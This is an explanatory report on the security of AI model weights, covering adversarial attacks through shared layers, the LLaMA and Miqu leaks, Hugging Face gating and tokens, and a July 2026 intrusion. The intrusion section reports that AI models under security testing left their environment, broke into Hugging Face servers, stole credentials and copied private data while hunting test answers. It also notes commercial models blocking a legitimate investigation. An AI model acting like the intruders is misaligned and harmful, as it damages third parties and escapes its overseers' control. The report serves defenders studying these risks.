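The early layers of an image network detect simple features such as lines and edges, which are useful for almost any picture. Developers with few photographs therefore often copy these layers unchanged and train only the end of the network. Copying the layers also helps attackers fool the model with adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the model mislabel them.

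Let f stand for the public layers and g for the developer's private ones. The app's answer to a picture x is then g(f(x)). If the public layers produce the same numbers for x as for a different picture t, then

f(x) = f(t), so g(f(x)) = g(f(t))

and the app must give both pictures the same label, whatever g is. An attacker can study f on their own computer without ever seeing g. In practice the two sets of numbers only come close to matching, so the attack sometimes fails.

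Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, tested the idea on four image models, each fine-tuned from a public one:

| Task | Layers left unchanged | Model gave the wrong label the attacker chose | Model gave any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
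| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The models also differed in subject and training data, so the table alone cannot show that the unchanged layers were responsible. The traffic-sign model provides better evidence. The researchers tried matching the numbers at each layer in turn, and the attack worked best at the tenth layer, the last one that the two models shared.

When Wang and colleagues altered pictures only to make the public model answer wrongly, fewer than 0.3% of them also caused errors in the fine-tuned models, which have different categories and a different final layer. A public model therefore endangers a model built on it mainly when the new model keeps most of the public model's layers and the attacker knows which ones.

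Retraining every layer of a public model may not protect it. *Renofeation* (2020) reports that an attack designed for models with only a new last layer could also deceive fully retrained ones. Models trained from scratch resisted much better but were often far less accurate. Even partial retraining would be impractical for many developers, because it can sharply reduce accuracy when training data is limited. When Wang and colleagues cut the face model's training data from 90 pictures per person to 50, training two extra layers reduced its accuracy to 19.1%, while training only the last layer still gave 97.69%.

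Huang, Hu and Chen tested the principle on ten real apps whose models were all fine-tuned from MobileNet. They had the apps' own models, but TensorFlow Lite files are built only to run, and most methods of making adversarial inputs need a model that can also do the calculations used in training. The researchers therefore prepared the altered pictures on the public model that the app's model was built from. Averaged over 11 published methods, 23% of these pictures fooled the app's model, compared with 7% when the researchers used a randomly chosen public model.

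They also report a correlation of 0.93 between a model's similarity to its ancestor and the attack's success rate. The attack succeeded most often on two models that were more than 96% similar to their ancestors, one for Pokémon and one for skin cancers, but both were also easy to fool without knowing the ancestor. Pictures prepared on a random model fooled the skin-cancer model 31% of the time, and knowing the ancestor raised this by 26 percentage points, to 57%. Knowing the ancestor raised the success rate by the same amount for another app's model that was only 48% similar to its ancestor. With ten pictures per model, the experiment gives good evidence that knowing the ancestor helps, but much weaker evidence that it helps more when the models are more similar.

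The attacks have since improved. A follow-up, *Smart App Attack* (2022), succeeded against 38 of 53 apps, according to the survey *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Yujin Huang, the first author of the 2021 study, also co-wrote the survey. The survey describes another tool that uses ONNX, the exchange format, to turn a run-only model back into one that supports the calculations used in training, so an attacker may no longer need the ancestor for that purpose.

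According to the survey, these attacks are hard to carry out because the phone's user normally controls what the camera sees. This is reassuring for a skin-cancer app, whose user wants the right answer, but less so for the more than 100 banking and loan apps that Sun and colleagues found with models on the phone. Some of those apps check an applicant's face, and the applicant may be a fraudster.

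### Protection since 2021

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the closest thing to a repeat study, gives little sign that Android developers have become more careful. It collected 63,121 Google Play apps and found 403 with TensorFlow Lite models, four times as many as the 2021 study found in a collection of almost the same size, though from partly different categories. The apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones.

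Encrypted models made up 1.5% of the total, whereas Sun and colleagues had found encryption in 26% of the Google Play apps with models. This does not necessarily mean that protection got worse, because the earlier figure counts apps rather than models and covers every framework, and a search for TensorFlow Lite files can easily miss one that a developer has disguised. Extraction did improve, since Sun and colleagues' method recovered seven of the 21 encrypted models and the newer one recovered 19.

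Developers still start from public models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes fine-tuning models from TensorFlow Hub as common practice.

Apple has gone further to protect models than the Android developers in these studies. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes an optional setting that encrypts a Core ML model when the developer builds the app. Core ML is Apple's framework for running models on its devices. Apple told developers in 2020 that the model stays encrypted in transit and in storage, and that only the copy in memory is readable. The first time the app loads the model, the operating system fetches the key and stores it securely, so the app can work offline afterwards.

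The protection seems effective at keeping the key secret. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026), a security consultant's analysis, describes a failed attempt to obtain it. But Pastuszak could still make the running app's model process chosen inputs. Someone who can do that can use the model without its weights, and could train a copy on its outputs. Unlike the owner of a hosted service, the app's owner may never learn of the queries.

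According to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026), Apple announced Core AI in June 2026 as the official successor to Core ML. Core AI runs large language models on the device and supports ready-made open-source models. Encrypting an unmodified open-source model would not keep it secret, because the public can already download it.

On Android, some suppliers include model encryption in their frameworks, and other developers write their own encryption. According to the 2026 survey, unusual encryption makes extraction considerably harder. The survey also describes a way to tie a model to its app, so that a stolen copy gives useless answers without a key derived from the app's signature. This method adds about 0.4 seconds to start-up, but the check runs on the user's phone, where an attacker can tamper with it.

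Stronger protection needs hardware such as a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip where a program can process data that the rest of the phone can't read. One system in the survey runs an entire language model this way and takes 5.2–28.3% longer to produce its first word. But secure memory is scarce on phones, the fast chips that models rely on are often outside the isolated area, and developers lack a widely adopted tool that handles this for them.

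Some designs therefore keep only the most sensitive part of a model in the isolated area and disguise the weights that they send to the faster chips. The survey describes an attack called ArrowMatch, which recovered private weights by comparing the disguised ones with those of public pre-trained models. Its developers also proposed a stronger disguise, which takes more computing time.

App stores could also help, since every app passes through them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues propose that a store add a watermark, a deliberate mark that lets an owner recognise copies, to the models in the apps it distributes, and then test other apps for the mark. Their tool marked models in 327 of the 403 apps without breaking them. A thief can still take a marked model, and according to the survey, converting it to another format or filtering its answers may hide the mark. Watermarking can also reduce accuracy.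 In laboratory tests the loss was under one percentage point when the store had plenty of suitable data, but it reached 12.76 points for a traffic-sign model when the store did not even have the list of labels.

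## LLaMA and Miqu, two models leaked by authorised recipients

Some owners, unlike app developers, give their weights only to people they have chosen. Meta did this with its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and the French company Mistral AI did it with an early model later known as Miqu. The evidence suggests that both models were leaked by someone who had received the files with permission. Meta tried to remove the copies and Mistral did not, but both models' weights stayed in circulation.

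### Meta's release to researchers

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), few researchers could study how large language models work or reduce their faults, because few had the computing power to train and run them. Meta offered the weights under a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academics and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for access, and Meta promised to consider each application separately. Applicants filled in a form, and Meta sent the successful ones a personal download link.

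LLaMA was not an open-weight model, because the general public had no permission to download it, but some of Meta's descriptions made it sound more open. Meta announced that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, and its researcher Guillaume Lample tweeted that the weights were "open and available". Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) reproduced the tweet under a more accurate headline, which stated that researchers could apply.

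### The torrent

The Verge reported that a torrent of the model appeared a week later, on 3 March, on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) gives the poster's username as "llamanon" and says that the torrent contained the smallest and largest versions. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from others who already have it. Each downloader can also supply pieces to others, so the owner has no central server to shut down.

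According to The Verge, the leaked files matched the official ones. On the day of the leak, someone proposed on GitHub, where Meta kept LLaMA's software, that Meta add the torrent to its official download instructions.

A developer known as shawwn then published llama-dl, a short script that fetched the same files several times faster than the torrent. In an interview transcript, shawwn (2023) said the script downloaded them from Facebook itself. The leaker had apparently left their personal link in the torrent by accident, and it still worked.

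The link is good evidence that the leak began with an approved application, but it does not prove that the applicant was the leaker. The applicant could have passed the link to someone else or lied on the form. Meta could presumably look up whose link it was, but it refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge and did not publicly name anyone. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a Meta statement that said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

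Meta could have stopped strangers from downloading LLaMA from its servers by making each link expire after one use. This would not have slowed the torrent, which relied on a copy the leaker already had.

### Meta's takedown requests

People soon uploaded the weights to Hugging Face too, and by 4 March links to these copies were circulating on GitHub. Two days later Meta asked Hugging Face to remove the copies, and Hugging Face complied. In *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member, osanseviero, posted a notice of the request on one of the affected pages and invited Meta and the page's owner to respond in public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice.

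On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that contained a script for downloading the weights but not the weights themselves. Meta alleged that most or all of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

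These takedowns removed the most convenient sources. They also made it clear to law-abiding companies that Meta objected to the copies, which may have discouraged some from building products on them. But the torrent was still available, and in early March it took about six hours to download. That June, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describing the model as available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (U.S. Senate, 2023).

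### Derivative models and a new release policy

Researchers quickly built on LLaMA. A Stanford University team fine-tuned the smallest version to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Another derivative, Vicuna, became the basis for further models. On 19 April, less than seven weeks after the leak, the programmer Willison (2023) described in *LLaVA* a new model that could discuss pictures. Its developers had combined Vicuna with CLIP, the public image model that Raj and Varma also used as a thief model in their experiments.

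Some of this may not have depended on the leak, because Meta had offered LLaMA to university researchers, among others, and they could have worked from authorised copies. The leak made more difference to people whom Meta would have turned down or who would never have applied. For example, the senators' letter mentions people who used the model to write their dating profiles and automate their conversations on Tinder.

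The senators accused Meta of releasing LLaMA with "seemingly minimal protections" and said it should have expected the model to spread. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own computers. That arrangement would have avoided giving researchers the weights, but it would also have limited what they could do. The senators acknowledged that having the full model allows kinds of research that are harder with a closed system.

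A few days after the LLaMA leak, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research. After the senators' letter, VentureBeat reported that Meta was preparing a version for commercial use. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses but prohibited some others. It continued to publish weights in this way up to Llama 4 in April 2025.

In February Meta had chosen a limited group of researchers. People still had to request access to Llama 2, but Meta now invited almost anyone to download it, as long as they identified themselves and accepted the licence. On *Hugging Face*, Meta still asks users to enter their details, accept the agreement and wait up to a few days for a decision.

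Some people believe that the leak caused this change. One Hugging Face user later wrote that Llama 2 would not exist without it. The timing fits, but Meta already had commercial reasons to publish and may have been heading towards a wider release anyway. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success.

### The Miqu leak

On or about 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the language model miqu-1-70b, according to VentureBeat. An anonymous 4chan user posted a link to it the same day. The model's page did not make clear who had trained it, but it specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models.

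The model had 70 billion weights, and the uploaded files were quantised, meaning each weight had been rounded to take up less space. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model this size fills 140 gigabytes. At half a byte, it fills 35 gigabytes and can run on much cheaper hardware, with some loss of quality. Users guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

Miqu's performance attracted attention. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time, in most of the community's early tests. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 scored higher.

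A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the users' suspicions. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said that the leaked files were a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

Mensch's statement is the only public evidence about who leaked Miqu. Mistral had an interest in calling the model old, since this implied that its current models were better. But Mensch also disclosed that Mistral had started from a competitor's weights to build a product for early customers, and the company had little reason to invent that.

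Mensch proposed a change to the model's Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*, but did not publicly demand a takedown. The Decoder took the proposal as a joke and reported that Mistral seemed to have no plans to have the model removed.

Another user did ask for its removal, arguing in *Ethical issue(s)* that leaving it up would discourage companies from contributing to the platform. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it as a torrent. One commenter on Mensch's proposal objected to this attitude, calling Miqu a stolen model and saying that Mistral might have had good reasons to hold it back. By then several people had converted the files back to the larger 16-bit format, which makes the model easier to fine-tune but does not restore the precision lost in rounding. Removing the model would therefore have meant taking down many different files in several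 accounts.

### Tracing a leak by watermark

Mensch did not say how Mistral's watermark worked. A watermark that is the same in every copy can show that a leaked model came from Mistral, while one that differs for each customer can also show whose copy it was.

The owner can make such a mark by changing some of the weights very slightly. Suppose the owner secretly selects 10,000 weights and gives each a plus or minus sign at random. The owner then moves each selected weight by a tiny amount *d*, in the direction of its sign for customer A's copy and in the opposite direction for customer B's. When a copy leaks, the owner subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones, multiplies each difference by its secret sign and averages the products. The average is close to +*d* if the copy was A's and close to −*d* if it was B's.

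Rounding does not necessarily destroy this mark. If the typical rounding error is ten times the size of the mark, no single weight reveals anything. But random errors largely cancel out when averaged:

typical error in the average = 10*d* ÷ √10,000 = 0.1*d*

The mark is then ten times larger than the remaining error, so the owner can read it easily. With ten such groups of weights, each marked in one of two directions, the owner can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 customers.

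Some users wondered whether the leaker had quantised Miqu to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral itself had given its partners a quantised version, which fits Mensch's description of the leaked files. Mistral would presumably have chosen a watermark that worked in the files it sent out.

Two customers can also attack a watermark by comparing their copies to find the weights that differ. If they average A's copy with B's, +*d* and −*d* cancel to zero. Extensive fine-tuning may also weaken the watermark. An owner can instead make the model give odd answers to secret prompts, much as Krishna and colleagues planted errors, but fine-tuning can weaken this kind of mark too.

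Even an intact watermark does not stop anyone from running or sharing a model. It identifies only the copy, so if everyone at a customer uses the same file, it cannot show which employee leaked it or whether an outsider stole it from the customer's computers. Mensch's reference to an employee suggests that Mistral had other information, such as a confession or the customer's records. Mistral may have identified the customer from the watermark or in some other way.

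Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder named the employee or the customer. Mistral may well have known who both were and preferred to settle the matter privately, since publicly accusing an early customer could deter others. As with LLaMA, the public never learned who was responsible or whether they faced any consequences.

### How gated models work today

Meta and Mistral managed access themselves. Today, an owner can share a model with selected people through a gated repository on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Gated models* gives early research models as a common use of gating, which is close to what the two companies were doing.

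Every requester shares a username and email address with the owner, who can also ask for details such as company, country and intended use, or add a checkbox for requesters to promise non-commercial use. Approval is automatic unless the owner switches to manual review, which owners can handle with their own software. When Meta first released Llama 2, for example, it took requests on its own website and passed the decisions to Hugging Face. Other owners accept users only after they have paid.

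Hugging Face grants access to gated models only to individuals, so five engineers at one company must each apply to download a model. This gives the owner a more useful record than the company's name alone. If Mistral had shared Miqu this way, it would have known which of its customer's employees had downloaded the model from the platform, but not who had copied it from a colleague.

The owner can download a report listing each requester's username, full name on the platform, email address and status, and the times of the request and the decision. The report may omit the owner's staff, because members of the organisation that owns a model can normally access it without a request. The organisation can require them to apply too, but its administrators and the person who created the repository keep direct access.

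Businesses that pay for a higher tier can put several models behind one gate. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a user approved for one model in the collection gets access to all of them, including any the owner adds later. This is convenient, but an owner who approves someone for an old model could forget that the same person can also download new ones.

Owners can change their minds about a user at any time, in three ways:

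| Owner's action | What happens on the platform | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The user loses access and returns to the waiting list | Wait for another decision |
| Reset | The user loses access and receives an email | Accept the terms again and send a new request |
| Reject | The user loses access | Nothing, as that account cannot apply again |

A rejected user could open another account with a different email address. An owner who approves requests manually might notice this, but automatic approval would give the new account access immediately.

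### Why revocation does not reach a saved copy

All three actions affect only future downloads. The reason is clear from what happens when an approved user downloads and runs a model:

1. The user's program asks Hugging Face for the model's files and sends an access token.
2. Hugging Face uses the token to identify the account and checks that the owner has accepted it.
3. Hugging Face sends the files, and the program saves them to disk.
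4. The program loads the weights from the disk and runs the model. It needs no token for this and does not have to contact Hugging Face.

If the owner then rejects the user, Hugging Face refuses the next download. The user can still run the model from the saved files as often as they like, because Hugging Face checks permission only when someone requests files from its servers.

The same applies when a company runs the model for the user. Exoscale, a cloud provider, asks customers for a Hugging Face token when they import a gated model, then uses its own stored copy of the files. If the model's owner later rejects the customer, the model on Exoscale's servers should keep working.

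An approved user can also republish the model by uploading its weights to a new repository under their own account. The gate is a setting on the original repository, not part of the files, so it does not carry over. Unless the user turns on gating for the new repository, anyone can download the model from it without the original owner's approval.

*It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a paper about using language models to imitate people's writing, criticises gating as easy to get around, because direct copies and fine-tuned versions of a gated model don't have to keep the gate.

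A platform could catch the simplest cases by comparing the hashes of new uploads with those of the gated files it already holds. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so identical files have identical hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and quantising a model changes nearly all of its weights. A match also wouldn't prove wrongdoing, since some licences allow redistribution. Hugging Face's instructions for gated models don't mention such a check.

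### How common are ungated copies?

There seems to be no direct count of ungated copies of gated models. Researchers would have to list the gated models, find other repositories containing the same or converted weights, and check which of those repositories had no gate. They would then have to read each licence to separate permitted copies from unauthorised ones. Several studies have measured something similar.

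*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Over roughly the same period, three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for more than 22% of downloads of new models. The ten most downloaded new models included another uploader's compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, but none of Meta's own repositories.

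This shows that many people get models from someone other than the original owner, but not that they are avoiding gates. The converters also handle models that were never gated, and a compressed copy is useful in its own right to someone with an ordinary laptop. Longpre and colleagues also do not report whether the Llama copy was gated.

Other studies show how quickly copies multiply once a model is public. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 modified versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them, about 2.4 for each modified version. Many of these copies are in other accounts or on other platforms, so they remain available if the version they were made from disappears. *Monet* (2026) examined an independent archive of image models and traced 3,820 of its files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts.

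The copying is easier to police than the totals suggest, because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs study. A platform could restore many access gates at once by requiring a few prolific uploaders to keep them on the models they convert. This would not stop someone who deliberately leaks a model, because that person needs only one upload and can use a torrent instead.

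Owners may have very little time to react. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. The original downloads were not theft, because Microsoft had made the model public, but they show that withdrawing a popular model can achieve little, even on the day of its release.

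### Whether gates are worth the trouble

Critics can fairly say that gates mostly inconvenience honest people. In *Cannot download models*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked why a Llama download had failed and was told that Meta had rejected the request. The reply added that models could be downloaded without permission, although people should get it. The user who had asked Meta was left without a model that someone willing to ignore that advice could have obtained quickly.

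Decisions can also seem arbitrary. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had obtained access on Meta's website but not on Hugging Face. Another forum member explained that the model's owner makes these decisions and that Hugging Face does not normally intervene. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart, who gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology, asked Meta to reconsider a rejected request for an image model. hallowheart described non-commercial robotics research and offered more information.

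These are individual complaints, but the subject comes up often. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that access permission was the most common topic under access and licensing, appearing 85 times, mostly in requests for access. Such requests are a normal part of using a gate, so the figure suggests friction but doesn't show how many people owners unfairly refused.

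Defenders of gates can argue that even an imperfect gate is useful. It stops casual downloads, and people may be less willing to leak a model after giving the owner their name. The number of leaks this prevents is hard to estimate because prevented leaks can't be observed. In the LLaMA case, someone who had applied to Meta for access still leaked the model or let someone else leak it.

A gate also lets the owner make an agreement with each user. On the example page in Hugging Face's *My-Gated-Model*, users who register for access agree to the licence and all usage restrictions. This could help an owner whose copyright claim is doubtful, because a promise to keep the weights private may be enforceable even if copyright does not protect them. But a stranger who downloads a leaked copy hasn't made that promise. The owner may have a claim against the leaker, who probably can't afford to pay for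 the damage.

The third benefit is the record of who received the model. Its value depends on how carefully the owner checks identities. A leaker can use a false name and a disposable email address if approval is automatic, but an owner who approves requests manually can insist on a work address and contact the employer. Even then, if every copy is the same, an accurate list of a thousand recipients doesn't show which of them leaked the model.

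A separate watermark for each recipient would solve that problem, and the 2025 paper on personalised text generation proposes adding one to each downloaded copy. This would be awkward for a popular model, because Hugging Face would have to prepare a slightly different file for every user, and users could no longer confirm that they had the official version by comparing their file's hash with everyone else's. It would be easy for an owner with twenty early customers.

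Gates therefore suit a small release like Mistral's better than a mass release like Llama 2. An owner with a few known recipients can check their identities, mark each copy and warn them that a leak would be traceable. When there are hundreds of thousands of users, the owner can realistically hope only that most of them read the licence. An owner who could not tolerate even one leak would do better to let outsiders query the model without giving them the weights, although they would learn less about it.

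## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Some companies use private repositories on Hugging Face to store weights they don't share with outsiders. This gives colleagues and automated systems one place to fetch the latest version, but it also means the weights' security depends on both the company's accounts and the platform's systems.

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. They obtained some of the company's source code, a small amount of customers' private data, and credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems). Hugging Face concluded that the only customer files the models opened belonged to five datasets, so there is no sign that they took anyone's private weights. That may not mean the weights were well protected, because the models were looking for something else.

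### Who can open a private repository

When someone requests a file from a private repository, Hugging Face checks whether the account behind the request has permission to read it. The account must belong to the owner or to a member of the owner's organisation with a suitable role. People log in through a browser, while programs send an access token instead of a password. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds, which differ greatly in what a thief could do with them:

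| Kind of token | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Only what its creator selected, such as reading one model |
| Read | Download every private repository that the user can read, including those of the user's organisations |
| Write | Download those repositories and change any that the user can write to |

Suppose an engineer at a company with 40 private models writes a program that needs one of them. If the program contains the engineer's read token, anyone who finds the token can download all 40 models. A fine-grained token for the one model would expose only that model. Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for live products, and a separate token for each program so that the user can cancel one token without breaking the other programs.

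On 14 July 2026, Hugging Face added ready-made sets of permissions for fine-grained tokens, because choosing permissions one by one is tedious. *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) describes these sets, including one called "Full Access". An engineer in a hurry can therefore still create a fine-grained token with broad permissions.

Hugging Face explains how to delete or replace a token but does not mention an expiry date for ordinary ones, so a stolen token may work until someone notices. Systems that publish models automatically can avoid storing a token by proving their identity at the start of each run and receiving a short-lived one. Anyone who finds another person's token can cancel it without having any rights over the account, and Hugging Face then emails the owner. This adds little risk of abuse, because a malicious person who holds a working token could do far more harm by using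 it.

None of these controls prevents the platform from reading the files. Hugging Face encrypts data in storage and in transit, according to *Storage Buckets*, its description of a file-storage service that runs on the same infrastructure as the model repositories. This protects customers against someone who steals a disk or intercepts a connection. But the platform must be able to read a model file to scan it for malware, and it sends readable files to every approved user. An intruder who controls the systems that do this may be able to read the files too.

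### What paying organisations can add

By default, an organisation's repositories accept any kind of token from its members. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, organisations on a Team or Enterprise plan can require fine-grained tokens or require an administrator to approve each one. Their administrators can also list all the tokens with access to the organisation's repositories and look for any that are unused, too broad or long overdue for replacement. Tokens that administrators create for themselves need no approval, although they would be the most useful to a thief.

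The Enterprise plan lets administrators permanently cut off a member's token. It also offers service accounts, which belong to the organisation, so an automated system need not rely on the token of an employee who may leave.

An organisation can limit what each member sees by dividing its repositories into resource groups. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes giving each member a separate role in each group, so a company could stop its translation team from reading its speech models. This also limits the damage from a stolen token, since a token never has more permissions than its user.

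Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans* also lists single sign-on (logging in through the customer's own system), network security and audit logs as paid features. For storage buckets, the audit log records every upload, download, deletion and change of permissions, so an owner who notices an unfamiliar download can at least see which files were taken.

All of these features control what members and their tokens may do. Because Hugging Face's servers enforce those rules, the features offer much less protection against someone who has taken over the servers.

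### What the intruders reached

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run the live service. The AI system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that the platform's services used. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the platform). It also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. It was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

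Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of the answers to the test.

According to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They altered one private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. They had administrator-level access in several parts of the infrastructure less than 13 hours after first running code on a server.

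Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. As a precaution, it advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

An open-weight model helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in. The company first tried to analyse the intruder's logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

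### Customers' data and private weights

On 27 July Hugging Face answered the question it had left open about customer data, in a detailed timeline called *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the timeline's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the security tests. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches. The intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

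According to OpenAI's report, the models downloaded a 16-megabyte private archive and a 731-megabyte private file, both from a set of security tests called CyberGym. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Strangers may therefore have been able to see it.

If those five datasets were the only customer content the intruders accessed, they did not access private weights. OpenAI's account supports this, since it lists code, credentials and private data among the things the models obtained, but no weights. The main uncertainty is whether the records are complete. Hugging Face based its conclusion on the about 17,600 actions it could recover, and customers with private models on the platform cannot check this independently.

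A thief looking for weights might have done much more damage. OpenAI's models opened the 731-megabyte file with Hugging Face's own keys, without a token from the file's owner, so the owner could not have prevented this by guarding their tokens. Private models and datasets depend on the same system of accounts and permissions, so someone with the same access might well have been able to download private models.

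It is also unclear who would be legally responsible for such a theft. Schneier, a security technologist, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. One difficulty is that the law mostly concerns intentional access, and OpenAI says no human directed the models' actions. However, OpenAI had missed several warnings in the weeks before the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

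### Tokens left in public files

A thief usually doesn't need to break into the platform to reach a private model. During the July incident, OpenAI's models found in a public dataset 14 Hugging Face user tokens that had write access. People have been leaving tokens in public files for years.

In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub for such tokens and found 1,681 that still worked. According to SecurityWeek, these gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Of the users whose tokens they found, 655 had write permission, 77 of them to an organisation's repositories.

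Techzine reports that the researchers could have read 10,000 private models. With the write tokens, a thief could also have replaced models, including popular public ones. Maginative's *Hugging Face API Token Exposure is a Wake-Up Call for AI Security* lists Llama, Bloom and Pythia among those at risk. Lasso warned the affected users and organisations and urged them to revoke the tokens. It also found that an old type of token, which belonged to an organisation instead of a person, still gave read access although Hugging Face had officially retired it.

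Working credentials are still exposed on Hugging Face. The security firm Truffle Security searched every public dataset on the platform and found 221,303 of them, for many different services (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). They included 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation.

These numbers are small for such a large platform, but a single administrator's token could expose all of an organisation's private models. Either Hugging Face's scans for leaked tokens missed these, or the tokens' owners did not act on the warning.

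Attackers can also steal tokens through malicious uploads. Code hidden in a pickle file could copy any token saved on the computer that opens the file, and the attacker could then download the private models that the token gives access to. Safetensors files avoid this risk, but they do not protect a user who also runs a script from the same repository.

### Two exposures on the platform's side in 2024

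In April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz reported that someone who uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face could get beyond the area set aside for it. Hugging Face ran models from many customers on shared computers, and Wiz warned that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models this way. A separate weakness, in the system that stored the software for Spaces, could have let an attacker replace other customers' apps. Hugging Face worked with Wiz and said that it had resolved the problems.

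The researchers were testing the platform's defences and did not steal any customer's model. But they showed, two years before the July break-in, that an owner who made no mistake could lose private weights through a flaw in a shared service.

A real breach followed within weeks, when Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets of some Spaces, as Gülen (2024) reports in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*. Secrets are the passwords and tokens that an app needs to run. An app that runs a private model, for example, may hold a token that can read it. The intruder could have used such a token to download the model, or to replace it if the token also allowed writing. Hugging Face suspected that someone had accessed a subset of the secrets, but this does not show that anyone used a token to take a model.

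Hugging Face cancelled a number of the tokens, notified their owners by email and advised everyone to switch to fine-grained ones. It also removed organisation tokens entirely, the old type that Lasso had found still working. It said it planned to retire the ordinary read and write tokens too, once fine-grained tokens could do everything they did. More than two years later, its documentation still lists read, write and fine-grained tokens as options.

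### Which safeguards would have limited the damage

Tokens with narrow permissions would have helped most with the leaks that Lasso and Truffle Security found. People could still have left them in public files, but a stranger could have done less with each one. The July break-in shows that the same principle works for a platform's internal credentials. One of OpenAI's models obtained a temporary credential for a single server and tried to use it to see more of the system, but Hugging Face's controls blocked the attempt. Other credentials the models found were much broader, and one gave them an administrator's view of a group of servers.

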